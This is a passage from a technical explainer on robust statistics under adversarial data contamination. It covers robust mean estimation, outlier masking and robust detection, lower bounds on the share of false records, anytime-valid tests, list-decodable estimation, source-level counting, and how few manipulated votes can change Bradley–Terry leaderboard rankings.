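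Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, connect this difficulty to the well-known problem of deciding whether a network contains a small group of members with few links to outsiders. Under the small-set expansion hypothesis, no fast algorithm can always decide this. Hopkins and Li show that the hypothesis would be false if the existing approach of checking moments could beat √ε under bounded moments alone. A method that avoided such checks might still succeed. Another of their results covers every fast method, but it uses a weaker assumption about the honest data and a stronger, less standard version of the hypothesis.

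*SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) showed that fast methods can do better than √ε whenever the data has light tails. Many researchers had taken the above as a sign that they couldn't. If a distribution's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's in any direction, the gap between its moments and a suitable upper bound can always be written as a sum of squares. A sum of squares can't be negative, so this expression proves the bound in every direction at once, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

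This doesn't contradict Hopkins and Li, whose hard examples have only a limited number of well-behaved moments, whereas light tails control all moments. For any fixed t, a fast method can now reach an error of order ε^(1−1/t), even if the covariance is unknown. Evidence suggests that the number of records a fast method needs for this is at least k raised to a multiple of t, while about k/ε records would be enough with unlimited computing time. With 100 measurements, even a power of four would require 100 million records, so the filter's error of √ε is likely to remain the practical standard when the covariance is unknown.

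### Honest records with extreme values

Honest data can also contain extreme values, and the ordinary mean handles them badly when a very high level of confidence is required. For example, with 100,000 honest records of 100 measurements with variance 1 and unknown, possibly heavy tails, the mean can have a one-in-a-million chance of being off by more than 30, leaving out constants.

The filter reduces this to about 0.08, by the bounds in Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*. The analysis treats a few of the most extreme honest records as if an adversary had written them. For a failure probability of one in a million, it allows for on the order of 14 such records out of the 100,000. If an adversary has also replaced a share ε of the records, the error bound grows only by a term of order √ε. The guarantee doesn't require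 knowing the variance of the honest records.

Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, proved that this also holds for methods other than the filter. If a method without internal randomness gives an acceptable answer at least 90% of the time when an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the records (below 10%), its chance of an unacceptable answer on honest data is exponentially small in n, whatever the distribution of that data. The result applies to regression and covariance estimation as well as to means.

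The proof starts from the samples on which the method gives an acceptable answer despite any permitted corruption. A randomly drawn sample has at least a 90% chance of being one of these. Almost every other sample differs from one of them in only a small share of records, so it counts as a corrupted version of that sample and the method still gives an acceptable answer. The theorem covers the version of the filter that reduces weights, but not the random version, because its own random choices can make it fail.

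Some methods handle heavy tails as well as possible but fail against an adversary, so performing well on naturally messy data does not show that a method can withstand deliberate tampering. Cherapanamjeri and Lee show that a general procedure for making such methods safe against an adversary would first have to remove almost all the false records, or at least ensure that the remaining records have a mean close to the true one and a small variance.

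## Can tampering be detected, and the false records found?

The filter limits how far false records can move an estimate, but data that passes the filter's check can still contain thousands of false records. An investigator needs other evidence to tell whether anyone tampered with the records and which ones are false.

A statistical test for tampering starts from a description of honest data and calculates how often such data would look at least as odd as the records being tested. In data set B, honest response times have a mean of 200 ms and a standard deviation of 20 ms, so the mean of 1,000 honest readings will almost always fall within 2 ms of 200. A recorded mean of 203 ms shows that the readings don't fit this description, but not that anyone tampered with them, because a faulty clock, a gradual slowdown or a wrong figure for the usual mean could produce the same mismatch. To tell these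 explanations apart, the investigator needs other evidence, such as a second copy of the data.

A test can also miss tampering completely if the false records follow the same distribution as honest ones. But most adversaries want to change a result, so their false records have to differ from honest ones in some way.

### How much tampering a test can miss

A test that finds nothing is only informative if it would probably have found something. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, make this point about test questions that leaked into a model's training data, which is the other meaning of "contamination". Their formula also applies when an adversary adds false records from a fixed distribution. If a share ε of n records is false, no test can detect this with a probability above

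false alarm rate + ½ · √((1 + ε²ρ²)ⁿ − 1)

ρ measures how differently false and honest records behave, and is zero if both follow the same distribution. Otherwise, the chance of detection depends on ερ√n, where ε is the share of false records and n is the total number of records. If ε is halved, an analyst needs four times as many records for the same chance of detection.

Suppose trusted earlier runs show that a system passes 55% of the time, and a developer adds false passes until they make up 5% of the records. The recorded pass rate rises to 57.25%, and ρ is about 0.9. With 1,000 runs, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the change only about 41% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 3,000 runs, or about 76,000 if only 1% of the records are false.

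These sample sizes come from a standard approximation, which Shihab and colleagues found unreliable for small samples. It gave the wrong number of records in all nine settings where they checked it directly. Simulating the actual test in advance gave safer numbers.

### How false records hide each other

To look for individual false records, analysts often score each reading by its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, and flag any score above about 3. Take these ten readings, of which the last two are false:

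197, 198, 199, 200, 200, 201, 202, 203, 400, 410

The mean is 241 and the standard deviation is 86, so 410 scores only 1.95 and 400 scores 1.84. Neither stands out because the two false readings have raised the mean and inflated the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking.

Measuring distance with estimates that the false readings can't move much solves this problem. The median is 200.5, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that value, is 2. For normal data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives a correct estimate of the standard deviation, which here is about 3. The readings of 410 and 400 are then about 71 and 67 standard deviations above the median.

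If each reading is scored by its distance from the mean in standard deviations, the largest possible score among n readings is (n − 1)/√n. For ten readings this is 2.85, so a cutoff of 3 cannot flag any of them. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five length measurements, one of them recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The wrong value scores only 1.79, the maximum for five readings, but it scores 1,277.5 when the median and scaled MAD replace the mean and standard deviation.

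Masking can still occur in larger data sets if the false records cluster. When a share ε of the readings has the same distant value, each of them scores at most √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 3 when ε is 10%. An adversary could set 100 of the 1,000 readings in B to 1,000,000 ms, and none would exceed the cutoff. In the simulations in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), masking was also more of a problem when the large values were close together.

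Robust scores still depend on a baseline that is mostly free of tampering. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026) computes the median and MAD from the opening stretch of each recording, and warns that the baseline may be biased if the disturbance has already begun. An adversary who controls that stretch can set the baseline used to score the rest of the recording.

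### Records with several measurements

A false record may contain several ordinary readings in an unusual combination, such as a high request count with low memory use. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For a record x, it is

√((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

where m is the list of means and S is the covariance matrix. It measures how far the record lies from the centre, given how the measurements usually vary together. Masking affects it too, because false records distort both m and S.

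The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method estimates m and S from the most tightly packed part of the data. The analyst chooses a subset size h, at least half the total number of records n, and looks for the h records whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant grows with the volume of the cloud of points. The mean of these h records becomes m, and their covariance matrix, scaled up to correct for leaving out the outer records, becomes S.

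Trying every possible subset would take far too long. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) describes the usual shortcut. The algorithm starts with a small random subset, computes every record's distance from it, keeps the h nearest records, and then recomputes the distances from those. Each step shrinks the determinant or leaves it unchanged. The procedure can settle on a poor answer, so the software repeats it from many random starts and keeps the best result.

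In an example of 59 Italian wines with 13 measured constituents each, the ordinary distances flag no wines, while the MCD distances show seven clear outliers. With h near half of n, the method can withstand almost 50% false records, but its estimates are imprecise when no records are false. For records of two normally distributed measurements, the basic version needs about 17 times as many records as the ordinary variance to reach the same precision. A final step that brings back all records within a cutoff distance reduces this to about 2.2 times.

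MCD does not help with data set C, where the false records are no further from the centre than typical honest ones and stand out only as a group. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods when each record has more than about 20 measurements.

### When honest records look false

The usual MCD cutoff also flags 2.5% of honest records by design when the data are normally distributed, and Hubert and colleagues say it often flags too many. False records can make this worse by distorting the fit until honest records look like outliers, an effect called swamping. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates masking and swamping in ordinary regression, and shows a robust fit that flags all the outliers and almost none of the clean records.

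Robust scores are unreliable when the data don't follow the assumed distribution. A cutoff of 3 scaled MADs flags about 0.3% of honest readings if they are normally distributed. In the skewed response times used earlier to compare estimators, honest readings follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 ms. There the same cutoff flags everything above 567 ms, which includes 5.9% of honest readings. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) found the same problem in battery data, where the standard scaling factor of 1.4826 produced more false alarms than a factor calculated for the data's own distribution.

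Even a correctly flagged outlier may be a true record. In data on the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, Rousseeuw and Hubert found that robust distances flagged three dinosaurs that ordinary distances had missed. The dinosaurs stood out because they belonged to a different population, not because their weights were errors. An unusual reading may likewise come from a new type of device.

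### A lower bound on the share of false records

If the analyst knows the clean distribution, the records can show that at least a certain share of them must be false. Let P(A) be the probability that an honest record falls in some range A, and F(A) the share of all records observed there. Under Huber contamination, honest records alone contribute (1 − ε)P(A), and false records can only add to that, so F(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A). Rearranging gives

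ε ≥ 1 − F(A)/P(A)

Suppose 10% of honest records should fall in a range, but only 7% of the observed records do. The adversary can't remove honest records from the range, only dilute them by adding records elsewhere. Diluting 10% to 7% requires at least 30% of the data to be false.

A surplus of the same size is much weaker evidence, because an adversary can produce it by putting every false record inside the range. If 13% of records fall in the range, the bound comes from the records outside it, where the analyst expected 90% and sees 87%. The bound is therefore 1 − 87/90, or about 3.3%.

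The contrast depends on what the adversary can do. Someone who can replace records needs to move only 3% of them to create either a surplus or a deficit in the range. Someone who can only delete honest records can easily create a deficit, but has to delete much of the data outside the range to create a surplus inside it.

| What the adversary can do | Smallest ε if 7% of records are in the range | Smallest ε if 13% are |
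|---|---|---|
| Add records (Huber contamination) | 30% | 3.3% |
| Replace records | 3% | 3% |
| Only remove records | 3.2% | 23% |

These figures ignore sampling error. With 1,000 records and a range chosen in advance, a 95% bound under Huber contamination is about 15% for the deficit and 1.4% for the surplus. An analyst who searches many ranges for the emptiest one will find some deficit by chance, and so needs a larger allowance for sampling error.

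Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, use the whole distribution at once to compute a lower bound on the share of false records. For each candidate share, their method subtracts the honest part from the observed distribution and checks whether the remainder could be a distribution. If the candidate is too small, the remainder would have negative probabilities somewhere. The bound is the smallest candidate for which any such violation is small enough to be due to chance. A bound above zero also lets the analyst reject the hypothesis that all the records are honest. In simulations with 1,000 and 5,000 records, the 95% bound was correct 95% of the time when no records were false and 97–99% of the time when between 1% and 10% were.

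The bound equals the true ε only if at least one kind of honest record never appears among the false ones. In the earlier example of a 55% pass rate, the developer added only passes, so fails fell from 45% to 42.75% of the records and the bound is exactly 5%. If 30% of the false records had been fails, the bound would have dropped to 1.7%, although the true share would still be 5%.

The clean distribution must also come from a trustworthy source. If the system's true pass rate has risen to 57.25% since the earlier runs, the calculation will give a false-record rate of 5% when no records are false. *Contamination Estimation via Convex Relaxations* (2015) relaxes this requirement by allowing a set of possible clean distributions. A larger set makes such mistakes less likely but also lowers the bound.

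Shihab and colleagues derive a lower bound for cases where an analyst has no formula for the clean distribution but does have samples of records known to be honest and known to be false. The bound compares the average score of the suspect records, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the averages in the two known samples. It assumes nothing about the distributions, so it needs a very wide safety margin. With 200 records in each sample, the suspect records must score on average at least 0.22 above the honest ones before a 95% bound exceeds zero. When Shihab and colleagues used the bound in their own audits, it was valid but too low to be useful.

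### How often is a flag right?

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when false records are rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 records are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false records and 1% of the genuine ones. It flags 450 false records and 995 genuine ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. That share would be 83% if 5,000 records were false, and 4% if only 50 were. For 90% of the flags to be correct with 500 false records, the false-alarm rate on genuine records would have to fall from 1% to 0.05%.

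Deleting every flagged record can therefore bias the mean. If the detector flags the slowest 1% of honest records in B, deleting them lowers the mean by about 0.5 ms, which is more than eight times the sampling error with 100,000 records.

An analyst can also use the lower-bound argument to find the minimum share of records in a range that are false, without learning which ones. If the analyst expects 10% of all records to fall in the range but sees 13%, and the adversary can only add records, at least 3 in every 13 records in the range are false. If all the records in the range look alike, the analyst cannot tell from their values which are false.

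Grouping records by source gives stronger evidence. An investigator can't judge a voter's honesty from a single vote, but patterns across an account's votes can be informative. If each honest vote between equally good models were a coin toss, an honest account would have about a one-in-a-million chance of favoring a particular model in 20 out of 20 votes. Among 100,000 honest accounts, the expected number with such a streak would be about 0.1. With only ten votes per account, about 98 honest accounts would favor that model every time. Even the longer streak doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest user may consistently like one model's style. An adversary can also avoid long streaks by spreading votes over many accounts.

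### An adversary who knows the cutoff

An adversary who knows the rule can keep false readings just within its limits. Suppose an analyst of B flags readings more than 3 scaled MADs from the median, which puts the upper limit at about 260 ms. The adversary can replace the 50 lowest readings with readings of 259 ms. The rule flags none of the false readings, and the mean rises by about 5 ms.

The cutoff is still useful, because without it the adversary could have moved the mean by any amount. Checking the full distribution would reveal the cluster of readings at 259 ms. To escape every possible test, the adversary has to make the recorded data look like a sample from an honest service. With 5% of the records, they can then disguise a true mean of 202.5 ms as 200 ms, but they can't hide a much larger difference.

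Adversaries may also want to keep a real change from raising an alarm. In *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints*, Li and Neykov point out that altering a single record can return the mean to its normal value, which defeats a test based on the mean. Their tests withstand strong contamination, and they prove that detecting a shift in many measurements remains easier than estimating it.

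### Testing as the records arrive

Monitoring systems and leaderboards check their data continually, which causes false alarms even without an adversary. A team that runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on each day's honest data has about an even chance of a false alarm within two weeks, and should expect about 18 in a year.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An analyst who raises an alarm only when the money reaches 20 units can therefore look after every record and stop at any time, with a total false alarm rate of at most 5%.

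A standard way to bet is to multiply the money, after each new record, by a likelihood ratio, which is the record's probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the hypothesis. This method is very sensitive to false records. In a test of whether B's mean has risen from 200 to 210 ms, a single false reading of 1,000 ms multiplies the money by about 430 million. In 1965, Huber proposed clipping each ratio between a lower and an upper limit, which limits the effect of any one record.

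Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, turned this into an anytime-valid test. It keeps its false alarm rate even if an adversary sees the earlier records before choosing the next one's distribution, which can be any within total variation distance ε of the clean distribution. No useful test exists if ε is at least half the distance between the two hypotheses. For means of 200 and 210 ms, that happens when ε reaches about 10%. At a fixed sample size, clipping can also work when the adversary sees all the records first. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, for added records, it's enough to set the clipping limits as though ε were twice as large.

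A fixed ε at each step doesn't describe an adversary who waits and then submits hundreds of false votes in a row. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) prove that a test would have no power if its limit on each step allowed for such a burst. Under their alternative, each claim that one model is better than another comes with the number of false votes it can tolerate. The analyst doesn't need to know ε, and the method remains valid even if the adversary watches every published result.

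The gambler bets on the leading model with a fixed bet size λ between 0 and 2. A win multiplies the money by 1 + λ/2 and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2. A forged vote can therefore add at most ln(1 + λ/2) to the logarithm of the money. If the adversary changes a real loss into a win, the logarithm rises by ln((2 + λ)/(2 − λ)), about twice as much. The number of false votes the claim can withstand is

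ln(money/20) / (the most one false vote can add)

rounded down, for a 5% error rate. Suppose a model wins 600 of 1,000 votes and λ is 0.2. The money grows to about 3.4 million units, and the claim withstands 126 forged votes or 60 changed ones. By simple counting, it would take 200 forged wins or 100 changed votes to turn an even contest into this result, and the lower numbers include the allowance for chance.

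Khosravi and Huo run 14 bet sizes at once because the best one depends on the unknown size of the lead. They also prove that the number for forged votes is unsafe if the adversary can change votes after seeing them, because with enough votes such an adversary can almost always make it fail. Before publishing the larger number, a platform therefore has to decide whether anyone could have altered its stored votes.

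## What if most records, or whole sources, are false?

Once an adversary controls half the records, the two-truths argument rules out a single reliable answer, but an analyst may still be able to narrow the possibilities to a few. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a simple example in which half the records are real and the other half follow the same distribution shifted by a large amount. The analyst can report the average of each half, knowing that one is about right.

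### A short list instead of one answer

List-decodable estimation generalises this idea. It returns at most L candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is within a stated distance of the truth. A list of length on the order of 1/(1 − ε) is enough to estimate a mean.

Suppose 1,000 accounts each report one response time, and 60% of the accounts are fake. Honest readings form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 ms, as in data set B. A value is a candidate for the true mean only if 40% of the readings form such a curve around it. At most two such curves can fit without overlapping, because three would need 120% of the data. If the true mean is 200 ms, whoever runs the fake accounts could use 400 of them to imitate a service with a mean of 300 ms and scatter the other 200. The list of candidates would then be 200 ms and 300 ms.

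When the curves overlap, more candidates can fit the data, because one reading can support several of them. False readings can make 200, 246 and 292 ms all fit, however much data there is, so any list of two misses one of them by at least 23 ms. With the best choice of entries, the worst-case error is 23 ms for a list of two, 13.5 ms for three and 3.8 ms for ten.

The limit on the number of well-separated candidates also holds when each record contains many measurements. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches the proof for normal data. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half the area under each candidate's bell curve lies where that curve is higher than all the others. These regions don't overlap, and each must contain at least (1 − ε)/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/(1 − ε) candidates.

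Charikar and colleagues gave a fast method that assumes only that the honest variance is at most σ² in every direction. Its error is of order

σ · √(ln(2/(1 − ε))/(1 − ε))

which is about 2σ when 60% of the records are false, leaving out constants. The method first gives each record its own estimate of the mean and forces all the estimates to lie within a small ellipse. False records can affect the honest estimates only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and the method removes those that change it too much. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters and returns one candidate for each.

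Chen, Compton and colleagues showed that a longer list can be as accurate as the analyst likes for normal data. For an error of δ standard deviations, the list needs about

L = exp(C · ln²(1/(1 − ε))/δ²)

entries, where C is a constant. This does not depend on the number of measurements, but halving δ raises L to the fourth power. With 60% false records and C set to 1, L is about 29 for a δ of 0.5 and more than 10³⁶ for a δ of 0.1.

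The list can contain several candidates even when nobody has tampered with the data. As *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) points out, if the data consist of several equal clusters, the mean of each is an equally valid answer, so the list must cover them all. Candidates of 200 and 300 ms could reflect honest users in two regions.

### Choosing with a few verified records

Charikar and colleagues also proposed a "semi-verified" model, in which the analyst has a few carefully checked records as well as the large suspect data set. They expect about ln(L) verified records to be enough to choose among L candidates.

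In the example with candidates of 200 and 300 ms, a single verified reading is typically 20 ms from the true mean, but it is closer to the wrong candidate only 0.6% of the time. The correct candidate is based on about 400 honest readings and can be accurate to about 1 ms. If the candidates are 200 and 246 ms, one verified reading is closer to the wrong one 12.5% of the time, but the average of five is closer to it only 0.5% of the time.

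The saving can be larger when each record has many measurements. An honest record of 100 independent measurements, as in data set C, is typically 10 away from the true means. But choosing between two candidates depends only on the record's position along the line between them, which has a standard deviation of 1. If the candidates are 5 apart, a single verified record is enough to pick the right one 99.4% of the time. Estimating all 100 means from verified records alone, with a total error of 1, would take about 100 records.

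This advantage shrinks as the analyst demands more accuracy. To reach an error of δ, the method of Chen, Compton and colleagues requires on the order of ln(L)/δ² verified records. If 60% of records are false and δ is 0.5, that is about 13, compared with 400 if the analyst ignores the suspect data. If δ is 0.1, it is about 8,400, compared with 10,000. These figures leave out constants, and the method would also require trillions of suspect records even for a δ of 0.5, so for now the result is theoretical.

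The verified records must be a fair sample of the clean distribution. If the adversary only added records, an auditor can check suspect records at random and keep the genuine ones. When 60% are false, this takes about 2.5 checks per genuine record. If the adversary chose which records to replace, the remaining genuine ones may be unrepresentative, and the auditor needs fresh records from elsewhere. The analyst also needs a sound lower limit on the share of records that are genuine. If the true share is below that limit, the list of candidates may omit the right answer, although verified records that fit none of the candidates would be a warning.

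*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) treats this as a special case of a model in which each record has its own probability of being corrupted. Estimation is generally impossible if that probability is at least one half for every record, but it can be possible if the probability is zero for a few of them.

### Counting false sources

A short list is useful only if honest records cluster together, and single pass/fail results don't cluster. If 1,000 accounts each report one test run, 60% of the runs are passes and 60% of the accounts are fake, the honest pass rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The analyst then has to rely on the verified runs alone. If each account reports many runs, the analyst can compare pass rates across accounts, because those of honest accounts do cluster.

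When records are grouped by source (account, rater or device), the analyst should count ε by source, as in the earlier example of outside testers. Suppose 950 honest accounts cast 10 votes each and 50 dishonest accounts cast 200 each. About 51% of the votes are false, which is too many for any single answer to be safe. If the analyst first averages each account's votes and then weights the accounts equally, ε is only 5%.

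One person can defeat this count by opening many accounts, which computer security specialists call a Sybil attack. If there are 950 honest accounts, an operator needs 50 fake ones to control 5% of the total and 1,425 to control 60%. If opening an account is free, the analyst has no basis for assuming any cap on ε.

A better approach is to count something that is hard to duplicate, such as a verified identity, a payment card or a hardware key built into a device. Counting by network address can undercount independent sources by merging honest colleagues in the same office, while counting by device can overcount them if a thousand machines run the same compromised software and an intruder can falsify all their readings at once.

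### Many records from each source

If honest sources share one distribution and each sends m records, an adversary who controls a share ε of the sources can do much less damage than one who controls a share ε of single records. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved that the best achievable error falls from order ε to order

ε/√m

The false sources may coordinate and see all the honest records first. Even so, this order is the best possible for any number of sources.

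Suppose again that 1,000 testers each run a system 100 times, now with a true pass rate of 60% and 50 dishonest testers. A single run, counted as 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, while an honest tester's average over 100 runs has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If the dishonest testers each report 100 passes, they raise the overall average by 2 points, but their averages are 8 standard deviations above the true rate and easy to spot. If they stay within 2 standard deviations, they are much harder to spot but can raise the overall average by only about 0.5 points.

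The same reasoning limits how accurate any method can be. If two pass rates differ slightly, the distributions of whole reports of m runs differ by about √m times as much. The adversary can hide only a difference of order ε between these distributions, so the pass rates can differ only by order ε/√m. The table shows the unavoidable error for pass rates near 60% when an adversary replaces 5% of the sources.

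| Runs per source (m) | Unavoidable error in the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points |

Qiao and Valiant's results cover records with any finite number of possible values, such as a judge's grades. Their main method takes time exponential in that number, and they proved its guarantee only for ε below 1/900. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a fast method that works for any ε below one half, with an error larger by a factor of order √(ln(1/ε)). *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) independently gives a series of fast methods whose error approaches the best possible.

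Jain and Orlitsky's method is a version of the filter described earlier. For any set of grades, such as "good or excellent", it can compare how much the share of grades in that set varies between sources with how much it should vary by chance. A large excess points to false sources. It then removes sources at random, like the random version of the filter, but scores them by their distance from the median share instead of the mean. Each source removed has at least a 95% chance of being false. Checking every set of grades would take too long, so the method uses an approximation that finds a set with at least 56% of the largest excess.

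The proven bound on the error, summed over all grades, is 100ε · √(ln(1/ε)/m). With 5% false sources (ε = 0.05) and 100 records each (m = 100), this is about 0.87. The sum can never exceed 2, so the bound is of little use at this size. The method did much better in Jain and Orlitsky's simulations. With 1,000 records per source and 200 possible values, it was still accurate when 49% of the sources were false. When fewer were false, it was about as accurate as a calculation that used only the genuine sources. The most harmful false sources used a distribution at an intermediate distance from the true one, because distant ones were easy to detect and close ones did little harm.

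### When honest sources differ

Honest sources are rarely identical. One tester may try harder prompts than another, and devices may operate in different climates. Suppose the honest testers' own pass rates form a bell curve around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their averages over 100 runs then have a standard deviation of about 11 points. An adversary who replaces 5% of these averages can cause an error of 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 if all honest testers had the same pass rate. More runs per tester hardly help, because the error the adversary can cause never falls below about 1.3 points.

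Qiao and Valiant allow for such differences by assuming that every honest source's distribution is within a distance η of the target. The best possible error is then of order

η + ε/√m

The first term doesn't shrink with more records or more sources, because the honest sources may all differ from the target in the same direction. Jain and Orlitsky extend their method to this case, and *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) also allows for such differences between users.

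An analyst can test whether the sources are alike, but the result may be ambiguous. If 1,000 testers each ran 100 tests and all had the same 60% pass rate, their averages would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If 50 of them dishonestly reported 100 passes each, it would rise to about 9.9. Honest testers would produce the same spread if their own rates had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. In this crude attack, the cluster at 100% reveals the dishonest testers, but a careful adversary could imitate the pattern of honest differences. Assigning test prompts to testers at random removes one major source of honest variation, which makes any remaining excess variation more suspicious.

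If most sources are false, the analyst can again produce only a list of candidate estimates, but the list is more accurate when each source reports more records. With 60% fake testers and identical honest ones, a list of two pass rates can be accurate to about 5.6 percentage points if each tester reports 100 runs, and to 0.6 points if each reports 10,000. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) studies the corresponding problem for regression, where most groups of records may come from unreliable sources.

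### Few reliable raters

The problem is harder with crowdsourced ratings, because each rater sees only a few items and two raters may have none in common. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection when only a share 1 − ε of the raters is reliable. The others may collude and may know how the reliable raters behave.

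If most raters are unreliable, the manager has to rate some items personally. Otherwise, the dishonest raters could copy the honest pattern of ratings with the items shuffled, and the manager couldn't tell the real pattern from the copies. Reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so they form one large cluster. At most 1/(1 − ε) separate clusters can be that large, and the manager can use a few personal ratings to decide which one to trust.

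To find the clusters despite the missing ratings, the method estimates which items each rater would put in the top group, say the best 10%. It looks for a complete table of choices that fits the ratings and in which many raters follow similar patterns. Every rater gets the same number of top choices, because otherwise a spammer who rated half the items highly would have more influence than an honest rater who rated only a tenth of them highly.

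Neither the manager's work nor each rater's grows with the size of the collection, provided there are about as many raters as items. If the top group is a share β of the items and its average quality may be up to δ worse than the best possible (on a scale from 0 to 1), each rater must rate on the order of

1/(β(1 − ε)³δ⁴)

items. For 60% unreliable raters, the best 10% of items and a δ of 0.1, that is about 1.6 million ratings each, leaving out constants. The manager needs about 5,500. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number for raters is probably larger than necessary, but the guarantee is clearly of no practical use at this accuracy.

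The method also requires the reliable raters to make independent errors and to rank items in roughly the same order as the manager. Their errors may not be independent if the raters are language models with similar training, since they could make the same mistakes.

A simple majority vote requires a much larger share of reliable raters. If experts are right 60% of the time on a yes/no question and everyone else deliberately answers wrongly, experts must make up more than 83% of a large crowd for the majority to be right. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that when the experts are weak and the other raters may be adversaries, nearly the whole crowd must be experts.

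Careless raters are much less of a problem than dishonest ones. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings that all centre on the true value, but only some raters are precise and nobody knows which. For a single quantity and 10,000 raters, the best possible error is about 0.02 times the precise raters' standard deviation if 40% are precise, and about 0.2 times if only 1% are, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Estimating the value requires no list or verified records, because the careless raters' errors have no consistent direction.

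## How well do model rankings and test scores withstand manipulation?

Chatbot Arena collects votes on pairs of models and publishes a single ranking of all the models. Like most leaderboards of this kind, it computes the ranking from the votes using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### How votes become scores

The formula gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j is

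1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win. The operator fits the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side and scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 10-point lead then means a win rate of 51.4%.

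Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Operators therefore fix one model's score to give the others definite values. Chatbot Arena, for example, fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

A worse ambiguity arises if the comparisons don't link all the models. Suppose half the models have only ever faced each other, and so have the other half. Adding 100 points to every model in one half leaves every prediction about the recorded votes unchanged, so the votes can't show which half is better, however many there are. The scores are identifiable only if a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. A chain is enough because the formula multiplies odds. If A beats B 60% of the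 time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, even if A and C never met. (Each side of any split must also have won at least once against the other, because a model that never loses gets an infinite score.)

A few votes can shift ratings substantially when few votes link one group of models to another. If the only link between two groups is ten votes on one pair of models, split 5–5, reversing a single vote moves every model in one group by 70 points relative to every model in the other.

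### Why ranks are fragile when scores are not

Suppose one model leads another by 505 votes to 495, which puts it 3.5 points ahead. If someone reverses six votes, the count becomes 499 to 501 and the other model ranks first. But the gap between their scores moves by only about 4 points, which is well within the sampling error of about 11 points for 1,000 votes and would barely change win rates predicted from the scores.

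Each reversed vote takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the rival, so the lead shrinks by two. The order is secure only if the lead exceeds twice the number of votes that could be reversed. If an adversary can only add votes, or only delete them, the lead must exceed the number they could add or delete. If a share ε of the votes may have been reversed in the leader's favor, the leader needs a win rate above 50% + ε, which is the earlier bound on a pass rate applied to votes. This requires a rating lead of 0.7 points if ε is 0.1%, 7 points if it is 1%, and 35 points if it is 5%.

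On a leaderboard with many models, some votes affect the scores far more than others. A vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the outcome and the formula's prediction. If the formula gives a strong model a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win raises the strong model's score with a weight of 0.05, while a loss lowers it with a weight of 0.95. Deleting one such loss therefore has about as large an effect as deleting 19 wins.

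### What the worst few votes can do

Two studies searched public voting data for the smallest set of votes that would change the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues looked only at deleting votes, while *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also covers reversing and adding them. Trying every combination would take far too long, so both studies estimated each vote's effect with a linear approximation (the influence function from early robust statistics). They then picked the votes with the largest effects and refit the scores exactly to confirm the change.

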